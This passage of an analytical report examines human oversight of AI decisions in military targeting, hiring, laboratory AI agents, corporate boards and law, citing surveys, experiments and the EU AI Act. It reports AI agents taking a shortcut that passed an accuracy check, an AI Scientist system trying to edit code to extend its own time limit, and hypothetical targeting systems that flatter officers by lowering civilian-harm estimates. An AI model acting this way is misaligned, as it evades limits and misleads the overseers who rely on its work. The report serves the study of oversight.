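The officers and the military disagree about whether Lavender itself identified people as militants. Both could be partly right about the human review, because an officer given dozens of names a day may not examine each target independently, even under orders to do so. Outsiders cannot check the officers' memories or the military's statement against the system's logs. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has separately documented Israel's use of automated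 tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

### The case for speed

Defenders of these tools point out that armed forces made terrible mistakes without them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent either attack. Software can process more information than a staff officer, may pick up patterns that people miss, and does not get tired. A fair test would therefore compare Maven with the same staff working without it, but nobody has published one.

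Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI does in seconds work that took hours or days. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) describes a Senate hearing in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also named targeting among AI's advantages. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Lushenko, a more guarded supporter, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that such tools have been strong assets for national defence but need guidelines on how people use them and who answers for misuse.

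Speed could help people judge better. If a staff spends 50 minutes assembling a target file and 10 minutes judging it, and software cuts the assembly to one minute, an officer can spend 20 minutes on the judgement and still finish in 21. A commander could instead keep the judgement at 10 minutes and demand more than five times as many targets an hour. If the list then grows faster than the staff can handle, the time for judging each target will shrink too. Whoever sets the pace decides which of these happens.

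Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to use similar tools for larger decisions. The US military plans its daily air operations in a 72-hour cycle that includes nominating targets, matching weapons to them and allocating aircraft. This is closer to strategy than approving one strike, because it determines what the whole force will attempt. They believe AI could greatly shorten the cycle while preserving human judgement, but the tools they envision do not yet exist. They also found that much of the necessary data is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units do not share. A plan made without those files could omit facts that someone in the force already knows.

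Cooper's assurance met with scepticism at the Tom Lantos commission's hearing in September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their warning is compatible with what Cooper wrote, because an officer can make every final decision and still have little control if the software has selected what to show and the pace leaves no time to look elsewhere.

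### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In targeting, the worry is that people approve a system's recommendations too readily. Hiring records contain good evidence that people can also override them too readily. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

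Staff turnover in these jobs was high and expensive, so the researchers measured how long each new worker stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. But some managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who did this more often hired workers who left sooner.

If managers had mostly had good reasons for choosing yellow applicants over green ones, such as an impressive interview, those who overruled the test more often should have had hires at least as good as other managers' hires. Green applicants who were passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Where the researchers had data on output, they did not find that managers were giving up length of service to get more productive workers.

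Some of the overrides may still have been right. A manager who overrules the test ten times and is right four times has done worse than the test. The firms could see this only by looking at results across many hires, because each decision had a plausible reason behind it.

At MIT Solve, GPT-4's written reasons suppressed overrides that were often correct, while in these firms most of the damage came from overriding too much. The difference fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding across experiments that people improve on a system mainly where they are better at the task than it is. Predicting how long a call-centre worker will stay is a narrow statistical problem with thousands of past cases for an algorithm to learn from, a history that is missing when judging an unusual health project or a first factory abroad. The hiring result also comes from a simple scoring test that predates language models.

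Employers also expect human review to protect fairness, which length of service doesn't measure. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does in an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one racial group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Participants weren't hiring anyone, so real recruiters with more at stake might behave differently.

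The researchers had controlled the quality of the CVs, so a reviewer could defend almost any single choice, and the bias was visible only across many choices. A human reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time is unlikely to catch it. Employers would have a better chance if they compared selection rates across a few hundred decisions. There may be no such series for a strategic decision. If an AI system favours countries whose business press appears most in its training data, a single biased recommendation of Mexico looks the same as an unbiased one.

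### Overseeing agents in a laboratory

A targeting officer or a recruiter judges one output at a time. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, can make a mistake at any step and still produce a polished result. The system that drafts the refrigerator firm's proposals would probably be an agent, since it has to search for data, clean them, calculate returns and write up the results.

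In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in 2026, Passi and Singh studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory oversee AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The scientists give the agents ordinary research tasks and check whether they did the work acceptably. Passi and Singh argue that a person can step in usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers of the agents they observed had mostly provided ways to step in, such as approval prompts, and paid less attention to helping users understand what they were approving.

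One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. If five flies move at speeds of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, an agent that picks the middle one gets the right average of 10, but it might pick the fastest fly in the next batch and be 20% too high.

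An agent could likewise estimate Mexican demand for refrigerators from one city that happens to match the national average. The figure would agree with any published total, but the same shortcut might make the estimate for Vietnam badly wrong. Unlike in the laboratory, a reviewer of a five-year forecast has no correct answer for comparison and can audit only the method.

Such audits take time. Passi and Singh describe a test that asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, and the question mattered far less than where to build a factory. Asking the agent to explain itself would be quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

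A well-chosen warning sign can take seconds to check. In another task, an agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a plot of the two front legs should show one going forward as the other goes back. If the lines rise and fall together, something is wrong with the data, and the lead researcher can see this without reading the code.

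The same plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. One of the laboratory's programming languages numbers video frames from zero and another numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, it attaches every label to the neighbouring frame, and the curves look just as plausible. Passi and Singh offer the plot as an example of monitoring an agent while it works, but the team examines the records after a run rather than watching its agents continuously. The plot is therefore a good example of what to look for, but it is not evidence of how quickly people would notice a problem while an agent was running.

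The refrigerator firm could ask for similar signs while its system is drafting. For example, a forecast that Mexican restaurants will buy more refrigerators each year than there are restaurants would alert the firm to a mistake long before the system finished its four proposals. After the system's first day of work, someone could also check which countries it has discarded. None of the five checkpoints falls between approving the brief and receiving the options, when correcting the system is easiest.

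Steering, the third practice, happens before the agent starts. Users can restrict which files and services the agent can access, cap its spending or require approval for certain actions. They can also break up the task and supply context that the agent would otherwise have to guess, such as the owners' wish to depend less on one economy. Steering is demanding because users must anticipate what might go wrong.

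An agent may also get around a limit if it can change the code that sets it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When some experiments exceeded the time the researchers had allowed, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. If the refrigerator firm does not want its system to approach the Polish seller before the board has voted, it should withhold access to email rather than rely on an instruction in the brief.

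## What organisations report and what rules require

Two survey results from 2026 seem hard to reconcile. In one, 45% of executives reported having human oversight only for high-stakes work or not having any. In the other, the share of firms that bar AI from deciding alone in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. Both surveys were sponsored by companies that sell AI products or advice, and both results read differently once the survey questions and samples are taken into account.

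### What executives report

The 45% figure comes from Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, explains that a polling firm surveyed 518 American directors, vice-presidents and top executives in the first week of July. All worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy, so the results leave out firms without one.

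The 45% figure is a poor guide to how many companies leave strategy to AI. It combines the 30% of executives who said that their company gives AI autonomy on most tasks and steps in only for high-stakes actions with the 15% who said that AI works with full autonomy. Another 29% said that people approve most AI actions, and the remaining 26% said that people approve every action they can feasibly review. A refrigerator firm in the 30% group would still have someone review a decision about a foreign factory, since that is among its highest-stakes decisions. Even the 15% may have been thinking of tasks like paying invoices, which is Gillespie's own example.

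Zapier sells both automation and a feature that pauses an automated task until a person approves it. It benefits if readers conclude that they need some oversight but not at every step, which is what Gillespie recommends. Gillespie also writes that companies approving every feasible action get no better output than those that review only high-stakes work, but the article reports no measurements of output.

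Thirty-eight percent of the executives said that using AI without human review had already harmed their company, most often by forcing staff to correct or redo work. Of these, 49% thought their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the others. Gillespie suggests that overloaded reviewers may approve work they have no time to check, or that companies that watch AI closely may notice more of its failures. A third possibility is that companies added checks after something went wrong, and their executives now find the checks tiresome. One survey is not enough to tell whether the harm or the oversight came first.

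The other result comes from KPMG, an audit, tax and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the rise from 22% to 67% comes from a survey of leaders in the technology sector. Across all industries, KPMG put the share at 49% in the third quarter of 2026. Cybersecurity Dive gives 43% for the first quarter. KPMG surveyed 237 American business leaders that quarter, according to its *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). With samples of that size, the six-point rise could be chance.

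The jump within the technology sector is also doubtful. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) already put the share at roughly two-thirds. If the second-quarter figure of 22% is right, most technology firms had such a ban in March, fewer than a quarter had one in early June, and most had one again by the autumn. KPMG questioned 100 technology leaders in each of the first two quarters, and chance alone would almost never produce a fall of more than 40 points between random samples of that size. A change in the question, or in the kind of people who answered it, is more likely than firms dropping their bans and then restoring them. Other answers also moved sharply. The share of leaders who named workforce resistance as a challenge in deploying agents fell from over 60% in the first quarter to 30% in the second, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology*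 (2026).

KPMG's question is also broad. KPMG counts firms that have defined high-risk scenarios in which they prohibit autonomous AI decisions, which would include both a bank that bars AI from refusing mortgages on its own and a manufacturer that bars it from choosing acquisitions on its own. Either ban requires only that a person approve the decision, and nominal approval would satisfy it.

None of these surveys can measure the quality of review. Two firms could both report that people approve every AI action, even if reviewers catch 60% of serious errors at one firm and 5% at the other. The executives may not know what share of errors reviewers catch, because they hear mostly about errors that someone noticed. They may also describe rules that their staff ignore. In a separate Zapier survey of 548 American executives at larger companies, nearly four in five said that employees bypass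 governance processes to set up or change AI workflows faster.

In its second-quarter survey, KPMG asked technology leaders what triggers an override of an AI output. About half (51%) named a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements and 45% named a low confidence or quality score, but only 29% named a business judgement that differs from the AI's recommendation. That last trigger matters most for a strategic decision, because the Mexican factory may be legal and have a high confidence score, and the directors may still think it wrong for the owners. In the same survey, 67% named human oversight skills as a challenge in deploying agents, which suggests that many leaders doubt whether their reviewers are ready.

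It is unclear how much of the AI use reported in surveys involves strategic work. Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. That could mean asking for a summary before a meeting or asking for the whole list of countries a company might enter.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human review. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify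 safeguards for the customer to put in place, or both.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

- **(a) Understand and monitor.** Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on.
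- **(c) Interpret the output correctly**, using whatever interpretation tools are available.
- **(d) Refuse.** In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **(e) Stop the system** with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Clause (b) is unusual for a law because it names a psychological weakness of the reviewer. It doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and a provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen. But the laboratory experiments found that people still follow a system when they know it makes mistakes.

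Clause (d) gives a reviewer real power when there are alternatives outside the system's output. A recruiter who rejects the system's top candidate can interview another applicant. The refrigerator firm's board can reject Mexico, but its other three options come from the same system, and no clause requires anyone to check whether that system left an option out.

Clause (e) suits a system that acts continuously, such as one controlling a machine. It is less useful for a system that gives advice, because the harm from a bad recommendation starts after the system has finished. It also assumes that the system will stop, which depends on the developer. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, reported by THE Journal in September 2026, would require the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy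 and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and the company can change it at any time.

The fifth paragraph has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This makes Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy a legal requirement, and because the checks must be separate, the second reviewer can't copy the first. The Act doesn't require a second reviewer for other high-risk uses.

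Article 26 puts a matching duty on the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act leaves the employer to choose these people and decide how much time they get. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is or how to do the job, although the Act does state the qualifications. Qualified people may also pass the work back to a machine. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several OpenAI contractors who graded its models' answers lost that work for using AI to do it.

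These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that year gave companies until December 2027 to comply for the uses the Act lists. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators or courts interpret Article 14.

The list of high-risk uses leaves out most corporate strategy. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Most of these are decisions about particular people. The list does not include choosing a country for a factory or buying a competitor. Suppose the refrigerator firm uses AI to decide whether to close its home factory, and then to choose which 200 of its 1,000 workers to keep. The second use falls under the employment heading because the system evaluates individuals, but the first probably doesn't, even though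 it puts all 1,000 jobs at risk.

This gap is partly deliberate. The Act protects people's safety and rights, and shareholders who lose money on a Mexican factory have other remedies. It also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 doesn't apply to a staff officer choosing among AI-written plans either.

### Pentagon policy on weapons and plans

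The main American policy on autonomy in the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

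Software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action falls outside both definitions because it does not fire weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have neglected such software because they wrongly assume it leaves human judgement intact.

Their example shows how this can fail. An analyst asks an AI system for targets and gets a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. The analyst picks one and asks how to strike it, and the system matches aircraft with munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already in the area. The new plan needs a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the target's escape against the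 greater risk to civilians.

Under the directive, a munition is semi-autonomous if a person selected the target before the weapon engaged it, whether that person spent weeks finding the target or clicked on the first line of a list. A rule that begins with the weapon's use therefore does not cover the earlier steps, in which the system selects what to put on the list, ranks it and selects which plans to offer.

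The memo describes several ways those steps could go wrong even if the commander makes no mistake. An enemy could feed the system false sensor data. A system whose training rewarded confirmed hits could learn to favour easy, low-value targets over important ones. It could also give officers the answers they prefer, for instance by lowering its estimate of civilian harm when a higher one would hinder the mission. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments with advanced AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these faults could plausibly occur in military systems, but do not claim that they have.

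They make four proposals. The first would extend the directive to decision-support systems. Under it, a specific person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. People would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. The software would have to keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the software as a means or method of warfare. The second proposal would fund testing and security research, including trials under time pressure and in crises likely to escalate. The third would set reliability standards for purchasing, and the fourth would train operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail.

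Careful review at every stage would remove much of the speed that makes the software attractive. American doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases. If 100 targets each need ten minutes of review in each phase, the staff spends 100 hours on them. Commanders could refuse to spend that time, as they could in the Maven cases, and the six reviews could become quick sign-offs.

The accountability proposal is also better suited to checking targets than plans. A commander could examine every target in a course of action and not learn that the system had left out a plan with fewer strikes or a negotiated pause. In Payne's simulated crises, the models never chose a concession. An extended directive would catch this kind of omission only if it required someone to ask which kinds of plan were missing. The testing proposal comes closer because researchers can count how often a system offers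 restraint across many simulated crises, which a commander could not do during a real one.

### What directors must know before they vote

Company law covers the decisions that the AI Act leaves out. In most legal systems, directors must act with reasonable care, which includes informing themselves before they decide. Courts seldom consider whether the decision was a good one. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the *business judgment rule* and presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. They normally let a decision stand unless a challenger overcomes that presumption.

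The best-known case in which a challenger did so is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had no written summary of the deal or valuation of the company. They did not know that Van Gorkom had suggested the $55 himself, or that it was based on calculations of what a buyer could afford to borrow, not what the company was worth. Although the price was well above the market price and the directors were experienced, the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent for approving the sale without informing themselves.

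A director who votes for Mexico without asking where the 14.2% return came from is in a similar position to a Trans Union director who accepted the $55 price. A rule that "a human must approve" would have changed nothing at Trans Union, because the whole board approved. The law already puts people in charge of decisions at this level, and it also requires them to be informed. This is the best argument that requiring human approval is an inadequate standard for corporate strategy.

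Directors can't investigate everything themselves, so the law lets them rely on others. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely in good faith on anyone else the company chose with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence.

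An AI system is not an officer, an employee or, in law, a person. A board would be unwise to depend on the argument that the system's report is a company record, because the same argument would let a company avoid the rule for outside experts by saving their advice to a file. It is safer for an officer with relevant knowledge to check the AI's analysis, present it and answer for it. The board then relies on the officer, and is protected only to the extent that it has good reason to think this officer can judge the work. It would have weak grounds for relying on a finance director who forwards twelve pages from the system without examining the survey behind them.

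Directors can be liable even when they relied on a qualified adviser. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said a claim of reliance can be defeated by showing, among other things, that the board missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. An Australian court went further in 2011 in a case against directors of the Centro property group, who had approved accounts that wrongly showed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had also missed the error. The judge held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves and apply what they already know about the company. Centro's directors knew about the debts. The refrigerator firm's director who knows about the fire at the Polish distributor would likewise have trouble defending a vote based on a forecast that left it out.

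British law also requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They can take advice, but they can't simply adopt someone else's conclusion. A board that always chose the AI's first-ranked option could be accused of having stopped exercising judgement, even though any single vote might be easy to defend.

These duties are weaker in practice than the cases suggest. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies have done so. Courts also see the process mainly through minutes and board papers, which a company can prepare with a lawsuit in mind. The minutes can record that the directors "discussed the AI analysis at length" even if their approval was nominal.

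### Whether requiring a reviewer can do harm

All of these rules are based on the assumption that a human reviewer makes an AI system safer, or at least no worse. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some prohibit decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches have the same defect, since the available evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require.

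Green's second, more serious claim is that a requirement that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. A government that would not dare let an inaccurate algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial can adopt it once a judge has the last word, even though the algorithm is no more accurate. When it does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the judge, who had little chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

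Whether the requirement does harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a system would make 100 harmful decisions a year and a reviewer would stop 20 of them. If the organisation would use the system anyway, requiring a reviewer prevents 20 harms. If legislators allow the system only because a reviewer is promised, the requirement leads to 80 harms that would not otherwise have happened, minus any harm the old method would have done. Green has the second case in mind, which is realistic for controversial public systems that need political approval. The first case is more common in corporate strategy, because a private firm needs nobody's permission to ask a language model about foreign markets. The second can still occur in a firm if directors who would have refused to follow an AI system's advice accept it because "we have the final say".

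Defenders of mandatory review can argue that it is worthwhile even if reviewers miss most errors, because a named reviewer gives owners, courts and victims someone to question. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 61% of technology leaders said that a named top executive is accountable for decisions made with AI, and only 5% said that several roles or teams share accountability. An analyst who discovers that the Mexican market figure includes household refrigerators can also report the error to a reviewer with the power to halt the project. Without such a person, the analyst may be unable to do anything about it.

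This reply works only if the reviewer has real power. Someone who can be blamed but can't see the evidence, take more time or refuse without damaging their career is what Elish calls a crumple zone. Article 26 requires authority and support as well as competence, which in principle answers part of the objection. The directive that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want would name an accountable person for each engagement, and an officer who answers for a strike would likewise need the freedom to delay it.

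Green would replace the presumption in favour of human oversight with a burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This is a better rule than Article 14 for decisions an agency makes thousands of times, because the agency can run a trial and count the errors that reviewers catch.

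Green's test is harder to apply to strategy. The refrigerator firm can't run a trial of its board on fifty foreign factories, so a strict version of the test would stop it from using AI advice on the question. That would be strange if the alternative were a consultant whose advice nobody had tested either. The firm could reasonably test parts of the work, such as whether its analysts can find a false market figure. It would then know which part of the board's confidence was supported by evidence.

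## Tests of ways to make human review work

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to warn reviewers that the AI system makes mistakes, but a warning does little while they are using the system. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated AI system that gave wrong recommendations on one type of pattern. People without the system misclassified that type 4% of the time. People with the system misclassified it 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one. The warning helped more after the AI support ended, when the error rates were 24% without a warning and 15% with one. Other remedies change when reviewers see the AI's answer, how much of it they see, what they earn, or who argues against the answer.

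### Recording a judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether obstacles that make people think would reduce their reliance on wrong advice. In an online experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. When the system was wrong, these obstacles cut the share of participants who followed it from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time.

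Overall accuracy was 57% with the obstacles and 56% without them. Because the system was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the system was right. The obstacles seem to have made participants more reluctant to accept advice, with less improvement in how well they judged it. The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer is better than a short wait. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thought, and they liked the obstacles less than the immediate suggestions.

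In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants and varied only whether they received support from a supposed AI system before or after giving their own judgement. *Judge first, then ask*, a training guide that summarises the work, reports that people who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice first did better when it was right.

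In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), doctors did no better when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Doctors with only conventional references scored 75% and GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so the AI probably made few errors that answering first could have protected doctors from.

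GPT-4's second opinions were also less independent than they looked. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. This happened even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, according to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that AI judges are less independent when they see earlier scores. A refrigerator firm's director who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for it before telling the system that Poland looks best.

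Recording a judgement first doesn't stop people from moving towards the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated a percentage, saw the AI's figure and then moved about halfway towards it on average, whether or not this improved their estimate.

Under a stricter rule, the first reviewer is never asked to revise. In the version tested in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. According to *Judge first, then ask*, this rule beat ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets in the study, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The data covered more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, but all of it came from earlier experiments. Between a fifth and nearly half of cases needed the second person, depending on the subject.

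The rule works mainly by preserving the AI's correct answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the AI is right, the rule fails only if both people are wrong, so it succeeds 91% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the rule succeeds only if both people are right, which happens 49% of the time. Overall, the rule is right 80.5% of the time, better than any of the three alone. But in the cases the AI gets wrong, it does worse than one person working without AI, who would be right 70% of the time. The guide reports the same weakness in real data, where the rule filtered out wrong advice less often than ordinary review did.

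It is also unclear whether any of this carries over to managers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. It leaves open whether this would help, because accountants could anchor on their own mistakes. People may also overcorrect when their own view proves wrong, since di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) found that people became more likely to accept AI suggestions blindly after their way of framing a task unexpectedly failed. Rønning (2026) has registered a trial using managerial cases, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, but the registration contains no results.

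### Evidence without a recommendation

If an AI's conclusion sways reviewers, the system could show them its evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Each group of people saw different parts of its work.

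The main results concern the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was least confident about. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64%, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Search results and quotations without the reasoning and verdict were the only form of help that improved overall accuracy.

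In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at checking facts with practice, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence score lowered their accuracy. A firm that tests a review screen on new analysts may therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar contrast in decisions about tutoring. Written AI reasoning made people rely more on wrong suggestions, while highlighting passages in the original text had no significant effect. This is a reason for the refrigerator firm to give a reviewer the page of the industry survey instead of a paragraph explaining why the survey supports a 14.2% return. The order of reading may matter too. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a number pulled people's estimates more when they saw it before the background information than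 when they saw it afterwards.

A recommendation can affect reviewers without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI support, which GPT-4 had written in advance, was calibrated to be right 70% of the time. One group had no AI support, three saw a recommendation in some form, and one could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as the group without AI.

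In signal detection theory, the threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts and *F* is the share of false themes they accept. People with a higher *c* are stricter about accepting themes. The estimated baseline without AI was 1.16, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For someone with a *d*′ of 1, that change would raise *H* from about 25% to 37% and *F* from about 5% to 9%.

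This shift isn't necessarily a mistake, although Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias. If real and false themes were equally common and both errors equally bad, the best threshold would be zero, so the people without AI would have been too strict. A looser threshold could still be dangerous for an irreversible investment. People who knew more about the task were better at it but no less affected by the recommendation. People without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

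Showing people several of an AI's answers can protect less against its mistakes than showing none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's two likeliest answers still adopted its suggestion in 61% of cases where it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers were at less risk of this, but they were also about 25 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best kind of support differed between logical reading questions and visual puzzles, so a firm can't assume that a screen that worked for checking facts will work for judging strategy.

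More options can also make change more attractive. Medical Economics (2025) describes a trial in which doctors who saw several suitable alternatives were more likely to abandon the existing treatment plan, which was desirable when that plan was another opioid prescription. A board that receives four attractive ways to enter a foreign market may become more willing to expand abroad, so the option of not expanding needs its own page of evidence.

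### Paying reviewers and planting errors

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a short formula for the kind of trade-off between effort and accuracy that Huang and colleagues modelled. A person gains by accepting the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

where *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* is the cost of effort, *γ* the reward for a right answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny, people will defer until they are about 17 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. A bonus of *λ* / *P*(H) for each right answer they work out themselves removes this gap.

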